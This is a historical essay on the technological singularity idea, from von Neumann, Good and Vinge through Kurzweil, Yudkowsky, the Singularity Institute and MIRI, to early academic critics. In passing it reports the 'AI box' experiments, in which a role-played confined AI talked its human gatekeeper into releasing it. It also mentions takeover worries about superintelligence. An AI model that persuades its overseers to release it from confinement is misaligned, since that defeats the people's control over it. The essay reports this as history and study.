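# The technological singularity as a contested idea: the singularitarians, their academic critics and the demand for numbers

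## What do people mean by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which people can no longer foresee or control technological change, because an intelligence greater than theirs drives it. That intelligence might be artificial, or it might belong to people with technologically enhanced minds. Most versions of the idea assume a feedback loop in which a mind that can improve minds produces one that is better at doing so, and the next round goes faster. Writers on the subject call the result superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

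The idea developed among mathematicians and science-fiction writers. In the 1990s a community of believers formed around it and called themselves singularitarians, while most academics who noticed them ignored, mocked or doubted the idea. In 2026 the heads of some AI companies began to say that the singularity had arrived. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by the word, because people have used it for at least three different claims, which contradict one another in their strong forms.

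### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is second-hand. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam published a memorial article, *John von Neumann*, the next year. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing, and when he sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, he described it as written in haste and still uncorrected (Ulam, 1957), so the exact wording may not be reliable. The remark describes acceleration and a break in history but does not mention thinking machines.

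The machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave an argument that takes only a few lines:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
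4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. But it could still be unable to improve on itself, so step 3 assumes a little more than the definition gives. Step 4 assumes much more, namely that each generation finds a further improvement and that the improvements do not shrink or take ever longer to find. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and much of the later dispute is about whether that certainty is justified.

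Good had made an earlier version of the argument in a 1959 lecture at IBM, from which Stafforini reproduces a passage. In that version, the process starts with a machine "good enough" to be set to work on designing a better one. This requires less than the 1965 definition, since such a machine need not surpass anyone at history or law. Good left open whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

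Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied von Neumann's word to Good's machines. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In its central image, recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole once people create intelligences greater than their own. Vinge was thinking partly of a problem for novelists, who cannot extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future if they take this idea seriously.

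The metaphor comes from physics, which took the term from mathematics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that a mathematical singularity is a point where an equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful results. Models of black holes have such a point at their centre. An event horizon surrounds it, and no light escapes from inside that boundary, so nobody outside can see in.

Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) developed the image into a thesis in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building artificial intelligence. He argued by analogy that the break would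 be sharp. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals.

Vinge thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". He thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but missed its worst consequence, that such a machine would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits. Vinge also distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which is human-like but runs at high speed, from a strongly superhuman one, which differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of fast-forwarded dog thought would ever add up to a human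 insight. If he was wrong about the singularity, he wrote, hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design, and people would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever woke up.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these ideas to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but unlike Good, who worked from a definition, he argued from the historical record. His law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially, with each advance speeding the next, and he supports it with charts of past trends. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the introduction to a volume of essays for and against, set out the reasoning that he shares with other advocates. These advocates argue that technology has long been accelerating and that there are good reasons to expect several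 more decades of this. If the acceleration continues, they say, it will transform bodies, minds, societies and economies, so the transformation is likely. This reasoning is older than the computer. Eden and colleagues point out that the American writer Henry Adams proposed a formula for technological acceleration in 1904, using coal consumption as the measure, and five years later drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line.

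### Three schools that contradict one another

By 2007, popular discussion had mixed these lines of thought together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a prominent singularitarian, tried to separate them by distinguishing three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one (Yudkowsky 2007).

He called the first school Accelerating Change and put Kurzweil in it. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in the past, and that they are wrong because new technology speeds up further technological change. The strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

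Vinge's school, Event Horizon, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by better brains will be different in kind. In the strong version, that future is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Anyone who could predict exactly where it would move would have to play chess as well as it does.

The third, Intelligence Explosion, is the view of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a critical mass of uranium triggers more than one other. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and would reach superintelligence before physical limits stopped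 it.

The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Someone might, for example, describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which holds that the future after the singularity cannot be predicted. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because faster minds would be doing the research by then and the old curve would be far too low.

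Yudkowsky does not spell out the remaining conflict, between the intelligence explosion and the event horizon, but it is easy to see. Anyone who says that runaway self-improvement will carry machines up to the physical limits is already predicting something about what comes after the singularity. The two views can be reconciled if only the details are unpredictable, just as a weak player cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves but can foresee that it will win, though this means giving up the claim that the future is "absolutely" unpredictable.

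Individual authors do not fit neatly into one school either. Eden and colleagues count Kurzweil, the best-known extrapolator, among those who see the singularity as a barrier beyond which nobody can predict or understand events. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet in his 1993 essay he guesses at what lies there, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves.

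The Extropians, an early futurist movement, used to define the singularity as the moment when technological development is at its fastest and is about to slow down. Yudkowsky objected that this definition is only a label, because nothing follows from it.

### The strict mathematical sense

Few of these accounts describe a singularity in the mathematical sense. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter did so in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), defining it as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Exponential growth does not meet this definition, because its value on any given date is finite. A true singularity requires the doubling time itself to shrink.

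Hutter quotes an illustration that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines as able as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

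2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit inside it. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this in the strict sense. He would accept a vast but finite change, such as the conversion of the whole planet into the most efficient computer possible, as a reasonable approximation.

The sum concerns speed, which may not be the same thing as intelligence. Hutter therefore separates a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. He considers a simulated society in which the inhabitants' minds and surroundings all speed up together. The inhabitants might notice nothing, but human observers outside would soon be unable to follow events, and the society might come to look like random noise to them. Vinge's distinction between fast minds and different minds raises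 the same difficulty, and a claim that "intelligence will explode" is incomplete until its author says whether they mean speed or intelligence.

### What the careful accounts share

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who spent years collecting such accounts, thinks they disagree less than they seem to. In a 2012 introduction, he and his colleagues named two features common to all of them, acceleration and discontinuity. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Eden added superintelligence, which he said the earlier definition had taken for granted. He concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share these three features.

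Writers on the singularity give very different weight to acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means a growing rate of increase in some quantity. For Good the quantity is intelligence, for Kurzweil computations per second at a fixed price, and for others economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which may last hours on some accounts and decades on others. Superintelligence means minds so capable that measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

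| Author | Main stress | Treatment of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him | Acceleration that ends in a discontinuity | No mention of superintelligence |
| Good | Superintelligence | Acceleration comes from machines designing machines; the break is that people fall far behind |
| Vinge | Discontinuity, with superintelligence as its cause | Acceleration in hardware leads up to the event, and progress speeds up again after it |
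| Kurzweil | Acceleration | Superintelligence comes from merging people with technology; he also speaks of a "rupture" in history |
| Yudkowsky | Superintelligence, reached by feedback | Acceleration need not follow a smooth curve |

The definition is useful because it can exclude some claims. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank that step above earlier ones. Eden therefore treats him as a critic who rejects only discontinuity. The definition also excludes the remark to which Eden traces the term, if Vinge read von Neumann correctly. "Acceleration" is still broad, since it may refer to IQ, economic output or the price of computing. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, addresses this by requiring an advocate first to specify a quantity, then to claim that its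 growth will accelerate, and then to claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

Eden makes a separate distinction between a singularity of machines, in which artificial minds overtake people, and a singularity of enhanced humans, who merge with their technology and overcome ageing and disease. He observes that writers usually present the first as one of the greatest threats to human existence and the second as a triumph, so two people can use the same word for opposite outcomes. He complains that newspapers confuse the two, and that even a magazine article meant to debunk myths about AI did so. Vinge doesn't fit this division neatly, because he hoped enhancement would be the safer path but then worried that it would create a sinister elite, with millions of years of evolved competitiveness behind it.

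### Why the ambiguity matters

Evidence that chips have stopped getting faster weakens a forecast that extrapolates chip speeds, but not Good's argument, which assumes only machines that can design better machines. A critic could answer Good by showing that such machines would soon run out of improvements, but that would not refute the claim that minds greater than ours would be hard to predict. In each case an advocate can reply, often correctly, that the critic has refuted the wrong version of the singularity. Eden's group ran into this problem early. Eden writes that by 2009 it was still unclear what the arguments under attack were.

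Advocates have added to the confusion. Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste", but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from his own institute that he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, introduces Good's intelligence explosion and adds that later authors called it the singularity, citing Vinge and Kurzweil. Futurists who write their own definitions tend to combine several claims. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it as a radical break in history that is caused by AI more intelligent than people, takes at most about a decade, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This definition leaves out enhanced humans as a cause and excludes a slow transition.

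*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, divides even the narrower term "intelligence explosion" according to what AI has to improve. In a software explosion, better AI programs are enough. An AI-technology explosion also requires AI to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion requires it to improve chip manufacture too, which is slower because factories have to be built. Forethought argues that if the feedback loop from software alone is too weak to cause an explosion, one of the loops that include hardware might still cause one.

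## Who were the singularitarians, and what became of them?

The singularitarians came out of the Extropian movement, a group of futurists who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, Max More first published the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. An email list followed in 1991 and conferences from 1992. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined extropy, which Extropians wanted to increase, as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

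The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described the Extropians' "lifestyle futurism", which drew on Friedrich Hayek's economics, comic books, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), and had its own T-shirts, handshakes and names. Max More was born Max O'Connor. Another prominent Extropian, Mark Potts, went by Mark Plus. In 1991 he coined the word "singularitarian" for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity.

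According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on the Alignment Forum, Plus "didn't do much with" the word "singularitarian". Yudkowsky says he decided to build a singularitarian movement, asked Plus for ownership of the word, and got it.

Yudkowsky began with a mailing list in April 1999, when he was 19. His launch notice (Yudkowsky 1999) listed three common complaints about the Extropians' list: it had too little practical discussion, nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor. The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible", and he would approve each member himself. He thought the movement had plenty of intelligent people but not enough money, so he proposed to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Under the rules, nearly all discussion of ethics belonged on the Extropians' list,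 along with the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle, which would take up most of his time within a few years.

### What the Principles asked of a follower

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, published on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a singularitarian as someone who acts to make a singularity more likely, not just someone who believes in one. In *The Plan to Singularity*, published the same day, he wrote that he intended to spend his life making that future real.

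Four of the principles were part of the definition. A singularitarian had to have some idea of the singularity, though almost any version would do, from very fast economic growth to the conversion of the planet into computers. He or she also had to be active. Yudkowsky roughly scored helping when a chance came along at 25%, looking for chances at 50%, and planning and creating them at 80%. The singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology. Religious motives were acceptable if they stayed out of the engineering, but anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should use the name "Armageddonist". Finally, the singularity had to be for everyone, just as a libertarian has to want liberty for others as well as himself. A person who hoped to be the first to upload her mind to a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify.

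The remaining principles described what most singularitarians thought, and a member could reject any of them. One was the hope of endless growth for every human being. Another was independence, which Yudkowsky admitted might be mostly his own philosophy. It meant that someone who pays for another singularitarian's project is pursuing her own goal, so neither owes the other gratitude or obedience. He denied having any authority over the movement. When a correspondent joked a few months later that its members should be called "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky (2000) replied "This is not a cult" and told him to wash out his mouth with soap.

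In the principles, Yudkowsky also argued for haste. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a short global war, and thought superintelligence the better bet because an intelligence can at least have a conscience. Delay would not change the choice, he argued, and 150,000 people were dying every day. He supported stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, as with nuclear weapons, but opposed suppressing their development, which he compared to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. One reason was that rogue states would develop them anyway, and another was that a public that learned to fear nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI as well.

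The weak point in the argument for building a superintelligence first is the assumption that it would have a conscience. If it might be as destructive as nanotechnological weapons, getting it first gains nothing. Yudkowsky partly saw this, and wrote that dying in a singularity that exterminated humanity would still be less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war. In the revised text of April 2001, he says he had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical, but that things had "gotten a bit more complicated". He still thought this was probably true, but it was unknown whether such ethics would look like kindness to humans.

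### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians' list, and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses provided the first money. In an announcement in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself. In 2001 the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for building the seed AI, and cancelled it two years later.

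The institute was concerned early on with making AI safe and was still supporting efforts to build it years later, though people often tell its story as one of builders who turned into worriers. Less than a year after the founding, Yudkowsky (2001) was already asking in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* whether an advanced AI would benefit the world and how to design one that would. In 2002 he ran the first "AI box" experiments, in which he played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He succeeded in both trials that year. In 2007 the institute made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and the next year it helped found his OpenCog project, an attempt at general AI whose planned applications began with teaching virtual dogs to dance.

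The purpose that the institute gave on its tax forms changed more slowly. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the wording:

| Years | Stated purpose, in brief |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a "Friendly", self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying general AI, and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
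| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, publicity and advice; build one "as necessary" |

Safety already appears in the first row of the table, as a property of what the institute meant to build. By the last row, the institute regards building it as a fallback.

The sums were small. Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the board of advisors in February 2006. Timelines treats him and his foundation as important funders until 2015. Five years after Thiel's first match, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered to match up to $125,000. The institute reported a theft of $118,803 for 2009, more than the limit of Thiel's first match.

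### Seven summits

The Singularity Summit publicized the institute to a wider audience. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel started it at Stanford University in May 2006, and the institute held it every year until 2012, mostly in the San Francisco area and New York. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, says in his short history *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that the point was to get "geek heroes" on stage, since their presence suggested that the institute was serious even if they did not share its views. Yudkowsky and colleagues instead classed the summits with "academic networking" in their 2010 paper.

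Many of the speakers were not believers. The first programme included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that Kurzweil's timetable for human-level AI is not viable, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Later programmes included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell, and the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman.

At least one sceptic attacked the idea from the stage. Wood (2008), who attended the San Jose summit, reports in *The Singularity will go mainstream* that the science journalist John Horgan went through fields in which progress had been flat: nuclear fusion, infectious disease, cancer, gene therapy and mental illness. Horgan also told the audience that their rhetoric suited religion better than science. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially, but said that those which become information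 sciences do, and that medicine was becoming one. This reply protects the law of accelerating returns from Horgan's examples but makes it harder to test, because any field that stays flat can be described as not yet an information science. Wood does not record Kurzweil offering a way to tell in advance which fields will become one.

The believers on the programme also disagreed with each other. Vinge said that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed" and advised planners to use scenarios and read more science fiction, though he kept his own forecast of a singularity by 2030. Later that day, Kurzweil showed his growth charts, which he had extended to 2007. Dharmendra Modha of IBM said that his laboratory had simulated a rat's brain at a tenth of its natural speed and expected to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018, but no one had done so by then. Pete Estep, whose foundation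 wanted to connect brains to external memory, called himself a singularity agnostic.

More than 800 people came to the New York summit the following year. A weekend ticket cost $498, according to *Machine Intelligence*, Myers's (2009) report for *Forbes*. Two hedge-fund managers told her they had flown in from London because the singularity was vital to their long-term investments. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended, told her that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the subject.

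### Kurzweil's wing and Yudkowsky's

Myers reported two very different pictures of the future from the same event. Kurzweil, whom the audience greeted with wild applause, looked forward to brain implants that would extend memory and sharpen the senses. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, said humans after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish" are today.

The difference had existed for a decade, at first as a disagreement about what "singularity" meant. In a letter to the magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, which he later reposted, Yudkowsky (2001) objected to an article that defined the singularity by the rapid pace of change and by graphs of processing power. He conceded that this usage was common but said it was not the historical meaning. By 2010 the disagreement had practical consequences. Kurzweil predicted the future from hardware trends and expected people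 to merge with their machines. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law". They did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen. They also did not think it was their job to predict whether it would go well, and wrote that there would be no point in trying to change the outcome if it were already settled.

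The singularitarians feared that a superintelligent system might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone. They did not want to stop the research, and they thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because the benefits and competitive advantages of AI were so large. Their answer was Friendly AI, meaning AI whose motives are benevolent and remain so while it rewrites itself. To explain why this might be possible, they used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. A system that starts with good goals and can correctly predict the effects of its own modifications should likewise refuse changes that would corrupt those goals. The hard part is picking out such a system in the first place, and human values are too complicated to write down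 as a short list of rules.

Both camps wanted people to live until the singularity, though life extension is usually counted as the interest of Kurzweil's side. The subject had a place at the summits, and in 2008 the economist James Miller argued that people who expected a singularity within 20 or 30 years would avoid dangerous activities and take up cryonics to live to see it. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky, from the other camp, mentions that all four of his grandparents are alive and that he would like them to live until the singularity. The camps differed in how far they trusted the technology to produce good results without a solution to the problem of motives.

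They also shared people. Kurzweil's name was on the institute's board, in varying capacities, until 2010. One commenter on Fox's history, who had gone through the minutes, attributed this partly to a misunderstanding, since for most of that time Kurzweil apparently did not know he was a member.

Kurzweil and his partners founded Singularity University in 2008 and opened it the next year at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with NASA's support. The journalist David Gelles reported at the launch that it would teach biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Fox thought the university had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because Kurzweil wrote about the 2040s, when he expected the human condition to change beyond recognition, while the university taught students about the next generation of gadgets. Yudkowsky called this "technoyay". A reader objected that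 if the singularity means accelerating change, helping people contribute to it is singularity work. Fox mostly conceded, saying there was no sense in arguing about words.

### How the institute lost its name

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit and, according to Fox, the whole "Singularity" brand. The institute announced that it would spend the money on technical research, for which it was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and would change its name to prevent confusion. 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) reproduces part of the announcement. On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and said it had agreed to the change as part of the sale (MIRI, 2013).

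The contract is enough to explain why the old name went, but not why the institute was willing to sell or why it chose a new name that conveyed so little. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) gives part of the answer. In the institute's market research, researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", and the institute now wanted to hire such people. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research, which left the institute with little use for a movement's name. Fox noticed that the new name also avoided the awkward term "artificial intelligence". The term had been taboo in the software industry since the field's collapse in the early 1990s, and he recalled working at a start-up where nobody used it even inside the company.

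On his website, Yudkowsky writes that the word "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the institute began and has since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He tells readers to forget the word, then explains Good's intelligence explosion.

The meaning of "singularitarian" had loosened in the same way. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", in which the word means someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life, with no activism required. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, other writers applied the word to anyone who predicts a singularity, which is close to how Mark Plus had first used it. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists should call themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

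### Where the people went

By 2013 many of the institute's supporters belonged to a different community, which Yudkowsky had created partly to recruit for it. In 2003 he had told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The book turned into a long series of blog posts, first on the economist Robin Hanson's site Overcoming Bias and from 2009 on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded and which became the centre of what is now called the rationalist community. According to a commenter on Fox's history, writing about future technology had not brought in enough people who could think about it sanely, so Yudkowsky set out to teach people to think well and returned to AI afterwards. Fox had considered this a distraction, because he had simply come across the institute's website in 2005, but he came to accept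 that it had brought in better recruits.

The institute's own records support him. Its 2009 review, which Timelines quotes, calls LessWrong a key venue for recruitment and says many visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. Several of the institute's larger donors first made contact through Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In 2012 the institute spun off its teaching side as the Center for Applied Rationality.

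The connection to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, began with a rejection. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell corresponded with Tallinn about the institute's work, and in May 2012 he published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it. Karnofsky went on to help found the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had given the institute over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, well over a hundred times what Thiel offered in his first matching drive. Amy Willey Labenz, who had uncovered the 2009 embezzlement as an intern, was executive producer of the last three Singularity Summits and later organised EA Global, the effective altruists' main conference, in some years. Timelines adds that EA Global inherited some of the Summit's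 characteristics but does not say which, so this is harder to check. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form.

Most of the evidence linking the singularitarians to the AI companies shows only that people attended the same events or joined the same call. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 summit, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Christopher Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the last summit. But Pinker and Horgan also spoke at summits without becoming singularitarians. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was on the first phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011. He therefore heard the institute's case a decade before his company existed, but his presence on the call does not show what he thought of it. There is better evidence of shared work for Paul Christiano, who later led research at OpenAI on aligning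 AI systems with human intentions. MIRI (2013) records that in November 2012 he was one of four participants in a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection, together with Yudkowsky and two Google employees. The workshop shows that they collaborated, but not how much of his later thinking came from it.

The singularitarians' ideas reached the standard AI textbook early. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, appeared in December 2009 and was the first edition to discuss Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky.

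Yudkowsky's views later moved far from the *Principles*. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In 2000 he had wanted superintelligence as fast as possible and had argued against suppressing the development of even dangerous technologies, and in 2010 he and his co-authors had thought a treaty too hard to enforce. All three positions include the belief that machine intelligence will decide humanity's future.

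Some of the older vocabulary remained in use. A page on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, still described Yudkowsky as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute while advertising a book due in May 2026. Two of the movement's critics, the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, kept "singularitarianism" in circulation by including it in TESCREAL, their acronym for a group of Silicon Valley beliefs, as Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* explains. Some enthusiasts kept the older terms too. David Wood came home from the 2008 summit convinced that business plans without a section on the singularity would soon look incompetent. He later wrote a book on the subject, Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, and complains in its preface that when people discuss the singularity at all, they often treat it with scorn.

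## How did academics first respond to the idea?

For fifteen years after Vinge's 1993 essay, most academics did not respond to it. In *The Singularity*, the Australian philosopher Chalmers (2010) listed the exceptions in a footnote: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, and Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Most of the discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off. The idea's association with non-academic venues cannot be the whole explanation, because Good was an eminent academic and few of his colleagues had taken up his article either.

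### The engineers' magazine

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. The editors say in *Waiting for the Rapture* that, with a few exceptions, they looked for contributors who had neither embraced nor rejected the idea in public. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about consciousness, as did the journalist John Horgan. Rodney Brooks wrote about machine intelligence and Hanson about the economy. The nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones, the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann explained where they thought the singularitarians were short-sighted, and Vinge closed the report. The two sides did talk to each other. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists the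 magazine's executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, among the speakers at the Singularity Institute's San Jose summit later that year.

The editorial itself rejected Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely. It asked why a mere journalist should question this, and answered: "Because we all know it's wrong." The editors added that Kurzweil's timetable was suspiciously convenient for people who were afraid of dying, and that neuroscientists knew almost nothing about how a brain produces consciousness. These are objections to immortality by uploading. The editors thought it only "a matter of time" before somebody built a conscious machine, and Koch, Tononi and Brooks were also confident that this would happen. The editors described Good's sequence of machines designing better machines but gave no reason why it should fail, so a reader could accept nearly everything in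 the editorial and still expect an intelligence explosion.

The magazine also asked well-known technologists and scientists for their opinions. Stanford's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project, reports that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore thought a singularity unlikely ever to occur, even though many forecasts of it extrapolated Moore's law. Steven Pinker and Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, also rejected the idea. Hofstadter doubted Kurzweil's timetable, but in an interview that month, quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), he said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass it "certainly would spell the end of human life", and that he preferred a world in which computers were still very stupid. Because he dreaded the event without ruling it out, a simple count of eminent people for and against would misrepresent his view.

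### Nordmann's grandmother

The special report's most sustained attack was Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008). Nordmann, who taught philosophy and the history of science at Darmstadt, began by denying that technology has accelerated at all. Born in 1956, he had seen computers and the contraceptive pill change people's lives. But men had walked on the moon "with little to come of it", and biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected him. By contrast, his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime.

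Nordmann then turned to the chart that advocates like to show, in which productivity rises slowly for most of history and steeply after about 1750. He read it as a record of capitalism, an economic system that depends on growth. New markets and a finer division of labour raise output, but they are not technological progress.

Nordmann argued that even if technology had accelerated, nobody could simply extend the curve. Moore's law had held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it, and the industry expected to reach physical limits. Singularitarians extended the law indefinitely and then applied it to other fields, such as communication between brains and computers. In 2002 a person could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 the figure was 40 bits, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the method would be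 as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the user has to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that removing this limit would require far more knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. Nobody could tell from the trend in bits per minute when scientists would acquire that knowledge. He made the same point about chips that test a drop of blood for many substances at once, since doctors already had more measurements than they could use.

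Nordmann also tried to explain why such claims met so little resistance. Experts are quick to doubt extraordinary claims in their own disciplines, but in a large interdisciplinary project the physiologist and the engineer have to take each other's word, and everyone wants the collaboration to succeed. "Modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes," he wrote. This explanation fits government programmes, and one of his examples was a 2002 report by the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. It fits the singularitarians less well, because they had little money to hand out. It also does not settle whether the claims are false.

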